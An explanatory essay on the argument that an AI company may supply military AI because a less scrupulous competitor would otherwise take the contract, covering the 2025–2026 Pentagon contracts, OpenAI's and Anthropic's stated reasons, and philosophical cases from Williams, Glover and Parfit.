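# The "someone less scrupulous would take the contract" argument for supplying military AI

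## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to work?

A defence ministry offers an AI company a contract. The company's managers have doubts about part of the work, perhaps because the ministry wants to be free to use the model to watch its own citizens. They also believe that a competitor would sign the same contract within weeks and ask fewer questions. They lean towards signing because they think the surveillance will happen either way and will be less bad with their model and under their rules. This reasoning is the replacement argument, the claim that a firm may, or should, supply the military because otherwise a less scrupulous firm would.

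The argument is much older than AI. British politicians have used it to defend arms exports to oppressive governments, and Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* cites the former foreign secretary Philip Hammond as an example. Philosophers have discussed it since at least the 1970s, often using the case of a scientist who takes a job in weapons research. It became pressing for AI companies in 2025, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since that year) signed contracts with four developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. In February 2026 one of the four, Anthropic, publicly refused the Pentagon's new terms. Its competitor OpenAI signed a contract for classified military networks the next day.

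### What the developers sell

The four contracts went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon's AI office described their purpose only in broad terms, as "agentic AI workflows" (chains of tasks that a model carries out largely by itself) in "a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives more detail, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", to brief the Pentagon on what future models are likely to do, to train its staff and to play through simulated crises with them. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant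 commands.

Much of the resulting use is routine. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, staff can chat with versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The ChatGPT version supports paperwork in planning, policy and logistics, including travel forms, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Few people would want a special argument before helping with such paperwork. The doubts concern other uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the ways the Pentagon and other security agencies used the company's model, Claude.

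The most sensitive work happens on classified networks, government computer systems cleared for secret information that only approved suppliers can serve. The Pentagon grades its cloud services by "Impact Level", and GenAI.mil is at Level 5. Level 6 holds information up to SECRET, under rules set out in the *Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency. Users reach a Level 6 service over private connections, the supplier must run it on infrastructure separate from everything else it operates, and only firms under contract to a federal agency may offer one. DISA first authorises the service in general, and then an official on the military user's side accepts the risk of the particular use. Above that is Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official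 term for the most highly classified systems.

These rules matter to the argument because they limit who can replace a firm that refuses, and how fast. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms for Levels 6 and 7. But its technology chief, Emil Michael, described some of them, such as Amazon Web Services, as infrastructure companies, so fewer than eight could replace a frontier model with one of their own.

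### Red lines and "any lawful use"

A red line is a use that a supplier says it will not allow, even if the customer wants it. Anthropic's two red lines were mass surveillance of people inside the United States and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon's standard is "any lawful use", meaning it may use a model for any purpose the law permits. In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put that wording into AI contracts within 180 days. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

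Red lines and "any lawful use" conflict only over legal uses that the supplier objects to. Amodei's example is that US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. A contract for any lawful use would let the Pentagon do this where the law allows it, but Anthropic's red line would rule it out. When a firm calls its likely replacement less scrupulous, it is mostly talking about these legal but contested uses.

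Suppliers can differ in their safety stacks as well as their contract wording. A safety stack is the set of technical limits around a model, such as trained refusals and filters that monitor use. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed a Pentagon document that asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says that no active contract with the company contains it. Even so, a supplier could keep its red lines in its contract and deliver a model that refuses almost nothing, so judging which of two suppliers is more careful requires looking at their models as well as their contracts.

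### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The work will go ahead anyway, because another firm (the replacement supplier) will do it if this firm refuses.
2. The replacement supplier would do more harm than this firm.
3. This firm's accepting has no bad effects elsewhere.
4. Only the difference in outcome counts when the firm decides.

The conclusion is that the firm may accept, and perhaps that it should.

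Premises 1 and 2 are about what would have happened if the firm had chosen differently. A firm never learns for certain who else would have taken a contract it signed, or how well its own limits would have held up under one it refused. All the evidence on these premises is therefore indirect. It consists of earlier refusals, the terms that competitors accept, and how quickly the customer has changed suppliers before.

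Premise 3 is easy to forget because it concerns things outside the contract. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the 2003 Polish translation of a 1975 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist about to join a chemical and biological weapons programme. The scientist admits that his country would do better without the programme, but says that somebody else will do the work if he does not. Glover accepts this prediction, then looks for harms and lost benefits that it leaves out. The scientist could have spent those years on something useful, which the other applicants might not have looked for. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research because he does it. By refusing on principle, he might shift opinion among scientists a little, and he could campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A man who, for complicated reasons,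 takes a job he disapproves of may also come to despise himself. If he plans to work badly on purpose, he has to lie every day, and he may find it hard not to lie outside the laboratory too.

Glover does not think that such side effects always settle the matter. His counterexample is a scientist with no influence, a large family to feed and hardly any chance of another job. If such a person takes the job, the side effects outside the laboratory may be tiny. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have mattered a great deal. A frontier developer is surely closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist, because there are only a handful of such companies, and competitors, employees and the Pentagon notice what each of them agrees to. So a developer is making a strong assumption if it treats signing as having no side effects.

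Premise 4 is an ethical claim, so no forecast can establish it. It fits most naturally with consequentialism, which holds that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. Kagan (2011) writes in *Do I Make a Difference?* that under consequentialism, an act is wrong only if it makes a difference. Glover likewise finds the weapons scientist's excuse very hard to answer for anyone who judges mainly by consequences. Someone who believes that taking part in a wrong is itself wrong, even if someone else would do it, can accept the first three premises and still refuse the contract.

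### Two versions, and a different claim about hostile states

In the weaker, no-difference version of the argument, refusing changes nothing because an equivalent supplier steps in. This version doesn't need premise 2. Christensen calls its counterpart in the arms trade the "inconsequence argument", according to which an oppressive regime would get its weapons from somewhere anyway. At most, the no-difference version shows that signing is permissible. If signing and refusing have the same outcome, the firm does nothing worse by signing, but it has no public-spirited reason to sign, so if it does, it must have another motive, such as money.

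In the stronger, lesser-harm version, refusing makes things worse because the supplier who steps in is less careful. This version depends mostly on premise 2, and it can support a duty to take the contract. Glover's scientist also reasons this way. He plans to work as slowly as he can without getting sacked, so that the programme achieves less than it would with a keener colleague in his place. The AI equivalent is a developer that signs the contract to keep its red lines and its safety stack in the system.

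A company can easily shift from one version of the argument to the other. It may begin by saying that it would be more careful than its competitors and then, when asked how its terms differ from theirs, say only that the work would happen anyway, which is an excuse for signing the contract rather than a reason to sign it.

Both versions differ from the claim that a hostile state will build the technology, so one's own armed forces must have it too. Hegseth's strategy rests on that claim. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and adds that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (AI systems that do not quite do what their makers intend). The hostile-state claim is about what an enemy will do, whereas the replacement argument is about what a competitor will do for the same customer. People often use the two together, but they are hard to reconcile. If a competitor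 would supply the Pentagon just as well, one firm's refusal does not weaken the United States, and the race gives that firm no reason to sign. If no competitor could do the job, the race is a serious reason to sign, but premise 1 is false. A firm can consistently use both arguments only if a replacement would come but would arrive late or work worse.

The arms trade has a mixed version of the replacement argument, in which the replacement supplier belongs to a hostile or competing state. The title of the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* expresses a fear in US policy that foreign governments cut off from American weapons will turn to America's rivals. This version has little bearing on Pentagon contracts, since the firms in line for those are American.

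Only someone who sees harm in the work needs the replacement argument. Glover's scientist starts by admitting that the programme is bad. A company that thinks a contract is good can say so, and would want to sign even if it had no competitors. Most developers are in between. Amodei wrote that he believes deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and Anthropic sold to the Pentagon for that reason, without appealing to what others would do. For a company with such views, the replacement argument becomes relevant at its red lines, when the customer asks for something that the company thinks is harmful and that other firms may be willing to provide.

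### A simple test

The premises fit into one inequality. It is a home-made illustration and comes from none of the works cited here. Supplying does less harm than refusing only if

**h + s < p × (1 − d) × r**

where all harms are on the same scale and net of whatever good the work does.

| Term | Meaning | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| p | the chance that a replacement supplier takes the work | 1: the work goes ahead anyway |
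| d | the share of the contract period lost before the replacement works | 1: the work goes ahead anyway |
| r | the harm if the replacement supplies for the whole period | 2: the replacement does more harm |
| h | the harm if this firm supplies | 2: the replacement does more harm |
| s | the harm that this firm's accepting causes elsewhere | 3: no bad effects elsewhere |

Premise 4 has no letter of its own. It is the decision to let a comparison of this kind settle the question.

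The argument compares the harm that follows if the firm signs with the harm to expect if it refuses. The expected harm from refusing is the replacement's full harm, reduced to account for the chance that no replacement comes and for the time before it is operating. Suppose the replacement would do 100 units of harm and the firm 70, accepting does no harm elsewhere, and the chance of replacement is 0.9. If the replacement starts at once, refusing leads to an expected 0.9 × 100 = 90 units, so supplying does less harm. If the replacement misses the first 30 per cent of the contract period, refusing leads to 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 units, so supplying does more harm, even though the replacement is as likely and as careless as before.

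| Case | Harm if the firm supplies | Harm if it refuses | Which does less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement starts at once | 70 | 90 | Supplying |
| Replacement loses 30% of the period | 70 | 63 | Refusing |
| Starts at once, but accepting does 25 units of harm elsewhere | 95 | 90 | Refusing |
| Starts at once, but this firm is no more careful than the replacement | 100 | 90 | Refusing |

In the example, the firm no longer passes the test if the replacement is delayed by more than about 22 per cent of the contract period. That is a little over five months on a two-year contract, the planned length of OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. A more careful firm might do only 40 units of harm where the replacement would do 100 over the full period. It would pass even if the replacement started halfway through, because refusing would still lead to 45 units of harm.

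The table's last row shows the no-difference version of the argument, in which the two suppliers are equally harmful, so h equals r. Supplying then can't do better than refusing unless accepting does some good elsewhere. Without that good, the two choices are equal at best, and only if replacement is certain, there is no delay at all and there are no side effects. Refusing does less harm if any of these conditions fails even slightly, although politicians and companies tend to present "it would happen anyway" as the modest, safe form of the argument.

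The inequality is crude in several ways. It spreads the harm evenly over the contract, whereas a surveillance system might do most of its damage in the first month. It counts the harm as zero if no replacement comes. And s can be negative, if signing gives a firm influence that it uses well elsewhere. More variables can fix each of these problems, but they would be as hard to estimate as the first five.

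Nobody measures any of these quantities in practice, and even the delay is hard to estimate. In September 2026, about half a year after the Pentagon had moved to bar Anthropic, Michael said that roughly 90 per cent of the classified work had been switched to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The remaining work was still running on Claude, and a customer that keeps using the old model until the new one is ready loses little or no time, even if the transition is long. Anthropic had offered a smooth handover, with its models available on its own terms for as long as necessary. By this test, a firm that refuses and then helps its successor take over gives up most of the benefit a delay would have had. It may have good reasons, such as the safety of soldiers who depend on the system, but those are reasons to think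 that the work does some good.

The Pentagon is also trying to raise the chance that it can replace a firm that refuses, and to shorten the delay. Hegseth's strategy calls for systems whose parts the Pentagon can swap "at commercial velocity", and for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announces the eight agreements, promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. If the effort succeeds, a single firm's refusal will prevent less, and the case for signing will depend on whether the firm is more careful than its competitors and on what effects signing has elsewhere.

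For now, the estimates come from the firm that would earn the money, which has a strong incentive to think its competitors are eager and careless. Christensen distinguishes conditional arms exporters, which sell only if the sale is unlikely to make a difference to the victims, from unconditional ones, which sell regardless. Only conditional exporters are really relying on the argument. A developer that relies on it should likewise be able to say in advance what would make it refuse. In the example above, it would refuse if a replacement needed six months to get started, or if a competitor's limits turned out to be as strict as the developer's own.

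## Which AI companies have used it, and in what words?

The clearest use of the replacement argument by the head of an AI company comes from a staff meeting on 3 March 2026, four days after OpenAI agreed to supply classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to employees who had doubts about the deal. CNBC reported his words from a transcript, and Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) quotes the main passage. Altman hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would want to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". But he expected "at least one other actor", which he assumed would be Elon Musk's xAI, to tell the Pentagon, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want."

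These remarks cover the first two premises of the lesser-harm version, that another supplier is available and that it would accept fewer limits. The quoted words don't include the conclusion that OpenAI should therefore stay, which Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* attributes to Altman only in paraphrase. The quotation fits a commercial reading just as well, in which a customer annoyed by OpenAI's safety stack can go to xAI, so OpenAI needs better models to keep the business. Altman may have meant both. On the commercial reading, xAI threatens OpenAI's sales and is perhaps a reason for OpenAI to loosen its limits, but it doesn't justify having signed.

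### The reasons OpenAI published

Three days before the meeting, OpenAI had given the public a different account. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed two reasons for signing: the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting them, and OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic. Nothing in this account depends on what a less careful competitor would have done.

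The military's need for strong models is a direct reason to supply them. The wish to calm the dispute falls under premise 3, which concerns the effects of signing beyond the contract itself, and OpenAI expected those effects to be good. Altman expanded on this wish in a public question session on X on 28 February. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, he thought that events were on a path "dangerous for Anthropic, healthy competition, and the U.S." and had rushed the deal to change that. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, explained that the industry had reason to fear the government might nationalise an AI company or force one to deliver its technology on the government's terms. Altman presented the deal as a gamble. If it calmed things down, OpenAI would "look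 like geniuses", and if not, people would go on calling the company rushed and careless. In September the Pentagon was still moving its classified work off Claude, so the deal had not calmed things down by then, at least for Anthropic.

OpenAI's request for equal terms makes it harder to defend OpenAI with the replacement argument. If every developer can have the same contract, a replacement supplier can too, so the contract's wording gives little reason to prefer OpenAI. Any difference in care would have to come mainly from the safety stack. OpenAI claimed that its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified AI, including Anthropic's. But the lesser-harm version of the argument requires a comparison with the supplier that would have replaced OpenAI, not the one that preceded it.

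The company also denied that it had signed for money. During the question session it valued the deal at a few million dollars, against revenue of more than $20 billion. Those figures support the denial for this contract, but the price of a first contract is a poor guide to what the customer may be worth later. Altman reportedly told the same staff meeting that OpenAI was exploring a deal to supply NATO networks. In the autumn OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army who had resigned two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, described the appointment as part of a "trend" of OpenAI moving resources into defence projects.

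Altman does not apply the replacement argument to every case. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. In the public session, he said that OpenAI would not switch off its models over a lawful military decision it disliked. But Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal. If xAI really would do whatever the Pentagon wanted, it would take that work. Altman therefore says he would refuse at least one job that he expects a less careful firm to accept. This is hard to reconcile with premise 4, that only the difference in outcome counts, unless he thinks that refusing would do a lot of good elsewhere.

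### Anthropic's version is about building AI

Anthropic has published a fuller form of the replacement argument than OpenAI has, but applies it to developing AI in the first place. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, says the company believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, and calls this "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to "developers less focused on safety". This is the lesser-harm version of the argument, with both forecasts and the conclusion, though the first forecast is conditional.

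A month later, Anthropic (2026) used similar reasoning to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The previous version had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026, Anthropic argued that such a commitment could backfire. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

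The argument works differently for developing a technology than for taking a contract. Anthropic's competitors would train models whether or not Anthropic did, so its presence adds a careful developer to the field without removing a careless one. The case for developing models therefore depends on what Anthropic contributes, such as safety research or an example that others copy, and on whether its competition makes other developers move faster. A contract that only one firm can win is much closer to the case of Glover's weapons scientist, whose place somebody else would fill. The Pentagon's classified work falls in between, because several developers can hold agreements at once but each request goes to one model.

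Two days after the new policy came out, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Amodei justified military work as a way to defend democracies, but he did not argue that Anthropic should stay because a worse supplier might replace it. He called it "the Department's prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision", accepting that another firm might do the work. In the same statement, he said Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, to protect America's lead in AI. Some of those firms could presumably switch to other models, but he did not treat that as a reason to keep selling to them.

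Anthropic can look inconsistent because it uses the replacement argument to justify building the technology but ignores it when a customer asks for surveillance. But the lesser-harm version of the argument supports a firm only while the firm is more careful than its replacement. If Anthropic had accepted any lawful use and removed its safeguards, it would have been offering the surveillance it objects to on much the same terms as a competitor. Staying would then have done little good beyond whatever its other limits achieved.

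Amodei's statement that the company could not accept "in good conscience" suggests another answer, namely that comparing outcomes does not settle whether a company should supply AI for some uses. A firm that thinks taking part is wrong would refuse a half-measure from the Pentagon, such as a weak limit on surveillance that a competitor would not ask for, while a firm that only compares outcomes might accept it.

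Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons for a different reason. He refused to supply them now because today's models are not reliable enough, but he wrote that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. He evidently does not think that a competitor's worse product makes it acceptable to sell an unsafe one. Someone who accepted the lesser-harm version of the argument without reservation would disagree and say that Claude should do the job because a competitor's model might be even less reliable.

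### Microsoft, and the policies that changed

In 2018, Microsoft defended its military work with an argument that is easily confused with the replacement argument. The company was bidding for JEDI, a contract to rebuild the Pentagon's computing infrastructure, and some of its employees objected. Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) reported that they were particularly worried that AI could enable autonomous warfare. Microsoft's president, Smith (2018), answered in *Microsoft response* that the people who defend the country deserve its best technology, and that withdrawing would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" about using new technologies responsibly. Soon afterwards, at a conference in Lisbon, he told Versano and Heath (2018) that Microsoft would be more persuasive if it stayed engaged.

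Smith doesn't mention competitors here, and he could have made the same argument if Microsoft had been the only bidder. The benefit he expected was influence, a good side effect that makes s negative in the first section's inequality. To show that being a supplier brings this influence, Microsoft would have to point to a rule or military decision that changed because a supplier argued for the change, and that would not have changed if an outside critic had made the same argument. Smith did mention that Microsoft had sued the federal government several times, including over surveillance, which shows that a supplier can oppose its customer but not that it has more success than anyone else would.

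Smith also promised that employees who did not want to work on military projects could move to other teams, and OpenAI told its staff something similar in 2026. A transfer spares the employee's conscience, but the company can give the task to a more willing colleague, as in Glover's case but within a single firm.

OpenAI and Google have both dropped broad promises about military work. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote at the time that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition.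 Neither company's explanation is that someone less scrupulous would take the contract. OpenAI's concerns the value of the work, and Google's is close to the claim about hostile states.

The changes still matter to premise 1. In 2023 a developer that declined military work could not easily have named OpenAI as its replacement, because OpenAI's policy ruled the work out. By July 2025 both OpenAI and Google held Pentagon contracts. Companies' decisions about their own rules partly determine how many possible replacements there are, so a firm that says "someone else would do it" may have helped to make that true.

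OpenAI has since replaced its general ban with narrower ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the company had written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work.

### Are fewer limits a sign of fewer scruples?

The replacement argument depends on the assumption that a supplier with fewer limits is worse. Some people reject this and think a company shouldn't add its own limits to those set by law. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that OpenAI, in contrast to Anthropic, had "reached the patriotic and correct answer", Gizmodo reported. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, has long argued that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend their country. On this view, the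 firm that refuses is at fault, and there is no need to keep the contract from a firm willing to do all lawful work.

Altman holds part of this view. Earlier in February he had complained that Anthropic wanted to "write the rules themselves" for what people may do with AI. In the question session he said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, and surprised how many critics trusted unelected executives over officials who answer to Congress and voters. He plainly meant the remark about xAI as a warning, though these views alone would make xAI's supposed promise to do whatever the Pentagon wants sound like proper respect for elected government, at least within the law. He can hold both positions if he thinks officials should choose the missions and the developer should decide what its model will refuse, which is roughly the division of labour he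 described to his staff.

The fear that companies are too powerful conflicts with the replacement argument in much the same way as the claim about hostile states does. If another firm will take the work, the government can buy from that firm, so a company that refuses isn't overruling it. A refusal amounts to a veto over policy only if nobody else can do the work, and in that case premise 1 is false.

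### Every speaker is the careful one

Companies that talk about less careful suppliers are each referring to other companies. Altman meant xAI. Kahn reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said Anthropic's classified deployments ran with "reduced or removed safety guardrails", leaving usage policies as the main protection. In a leaked memo to his staff, quoted by The Decoder, Amodei judged safeguards like OpenAI's to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the memo.

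OpenAI and Anthropic can each be more careful than the other by its own measure, though not overall. Mulligan was comparing technical safeguards, while Anthropic had insisted on explicit prohibitions. A company can usually find some measure by which its replacement is less scrupulous, so it ought to say which measure it is using and why that measure matters for the harm in question.

The supplier that replaced Anthropic was OpenAI, which said it had the same red lines. On the day of the deal, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported a memo in which Altman told his staff this. The article also noted that a shared position among developers could make Claude much harder to replace. To use the lesser-harm version of the argument to justify staying, Anthropic would have had to show that OpenAI would keep those red lines less well than Anthropic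 could under the Pentagon's terms.

Altman would have a similar task with xAI, and the public evidence doesn't make it easy. Lewin said that OpenAI and xAI had both agreed to contracts that cite existing legal authorities and include agreed safety mechanisms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI added language on domestic surveillance a few days later, but in Lewin's account the two firms started with the same compromise. If he is right, the case that OpenAI is more careful depends largely on how its models behave. Altman would have to show that, on classified networks, they refuse harmful requests that xAI's model, Grok, would carry out, which hardly anyone outside the Pentagon and the companies can check.

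He would also have to show that OpenAI's deal takes work away from xAI. Engadget notes that xAI had signed its own classified deal before OpenAI did, so OpenAI's deal could not keep xAI out. At best, the Pentagon now sends OpenAI's models some requests that would otherwise have gone to Grok. These may well be the harmless ones, because if OpenAI's model refuses a request, the official could try Grok next.

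The hard part of Anthropic's broader bet to defend is the claim that powerful AI is coming "regardless". The company would have to show that it would arrive at about the same time without Anthropic, even though Anthropic trains some of the most capable models and competes with the firms it worries about. It would also need examples of competitors that adopted a safeguard only because Anthropic was at the frontier.

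## If someone else would supply anyway, is supplying still wrong?

Suppose the forecasts in the replacement argument are correct, so that if a developer turns down a contract to analyse location data that an agency has bought about Americans, a competitor with fewer limits is certain to take the work at once. The first two premises are then true. The remaining ethical question is whether a developer should always choose the less bad outcome, even if that means doing the bad work itself.

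People who defend supplying by saying "someone else would have done it" may mean different things. They may mean that signing the contract is permitted, that it is required and refusing would be wrong, or only that the developer's managers are not to blame. Blame is a judgment of people rather than of what they do, so a manager who signs on good evidence that turns out to be misleading may do the wrong thing blamelessly. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

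### George and the keener chemist

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and cannot find a job. His wife has to work instead, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue whatever George does. He also knows that if George refuses, the post will go to a chemist of George's age who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He is offering George the post partly because this other man worries him.

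This is the lesser-harm version of the replacement argument, with a family's needs added. A utilitarian (a consequentialist who judges outcomes by people's happiness or welfare) would say that George should obviously take the post. Williams doubts that George should, and doubts even more that the answer is obvious.

Williams traces the utilitarian verdict to what he calls negative responsibility. A consequentialist cares about what happens, and who brings it about makes no difference in itself. If George could have slowed the research by taking the post, he is as responsible for his rival's extra progress as he would be for his own. Williams objects that this leaves out the common moral thought that people are specially responsible for their own actions.

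Williams connects this thought with integrity. People build their lives around commitments to a person, a cause or a career, and George's opposition to chemical weapons may be one of these. A utilitarian counts the satisfaction George gets from it as one item among many, outweighed once the keen rival appears. George then has to work on weapons because another man wants to work on them faster. In Williams's view, someone who must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's bad intentions change the calculation no longer has a proper connection to his own actions. A utilitarian cannot account for this loss by adding George's guilt to the total, because the loss is not a feeling of guilt.

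Williams pairs George with Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers, as a favour to a foreign guest, to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the twentieth himself. Williams leaves room for the view that Jim should shoot, though he doubts that the answer is obvious. The stakes are much higher than in George's case, where refusing only lets some research go faster. This suggests that a developer may refuse a contract if the competitor who would take it is somewhat less careful, but that a very large and very certain difference could outweigh the developer's objection. Developers rarely have the certainty Jim has, since he can see what will happen and it will happen only once. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, whereas the people an agency wants to watch seldom ask a developer to take the contract.

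Even if Jim refuses, the captain still chooses to kill. If he told Jim that the refusal left him no alternative, Williams writes, he would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". An agency that turns to a less careful supplier after a refusal also makes its own choice. The developer may foresee that choice and should take it into account, but refusing doesn't force the agency to make it.

It is less clear that a company has integrity to lose. Williams is writing about what makes sense of a person's life, and a company has no such life, though its employees do. Some of them may have joined because of what it promised not to build. When Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not accept the Pentagon's terms "in good conscience", he could speak for himself and perhaps for many of his staff. A company can respect an engineer's objection by moving the engineer to another team, as Microsoft and OpenAI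 offered to do. The people who decide whether to sign the contract can't avoid the decision that way, so Williams's argument applies most directly to them.

### Clean hands at other people's expense

A consequentialist can answer that George keeps his conscience clean while strangers face weapons that his rival develops faster than he would have. Williams anticipated this charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness" and thought that it works only on someone who already sees the matter as a utilitarian does. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the job is wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's suffering, and calling him squeamish doesn't help settle whether that belief is true.

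Glover was not satisfied with this reply. His 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Someone who holds this principle can agree with a consequentialist about which outcomes are bad, but he refuses to be the person who brings them about.

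Glover doubts that a person loses his integrity by overruling a moral feeling. Someone revolted by animal experiments may think about how the experiments help medicine and decide that his first reaction was exaggerated. Moral feelings can also be hard to tell apart from habit. An atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty in bed on a Sunday morning. His guilt may feel exactly like a believer's, but he is right to ignore it. The Solzhenitsyn principle also depends on the idea that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting the same harm happen. Glover thinks that people would be more sceptical of this idea if they looked more closely at the usual arguments for it.

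Glover also suspects that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who did it. If a man can't bring himself to shoot one captive to save nineteen others, he has a horror of killing that it would be good for most people to have, even if it leads him to the wrong decision here. But if he explains that he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, Glover compares him to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire with an onion. She kicks away the other sinners clinging to her, and the onion breaks.

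On Glover's view, a developer whose replacement would be worse ought to sign if signing has no bad side effects, although people might still admire managers who could not bring themselves to sign. A frontier developer can rarely sign without bad side effects, such as setting a precedent. Williams ignores the precedent George would set because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds, but Anthropic and OpenAI are well known, and other developers may well be undecided.

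Many people would answer George's friend by asking what would happen if everyone did that. Glover thinks this fails because the answer depends so much on what "that" refers to. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but George is only considering taking a post that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. The philosopher David Lyons argued that once the description includes every relevant fact, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about George alone. Leaving out what other people will actually do avoids this result, but it can lead to disaster. For example, a country might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, while its enemies stay armed.

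### Harm that several people do together

A developer might also say that its own part in a surveillance system is too small to matter. In Glover's reply to this kind of argument, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes has done a fraction of it. A developer whose model handles one small step of a surveillance system therefore cannot treat its share of the harm as zero. This does not answer the replacement argument, however, because the villagers would have lost each bean anyway if another bandit had been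 waiting to take it.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tried to deal with this second problem too. Two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man made a difference, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that they act wrongly because they *together* harm the victim. To keep bystanders out of the group, he defines it as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This includes both gunmen but excludes Fred Astaire, even though the victim would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

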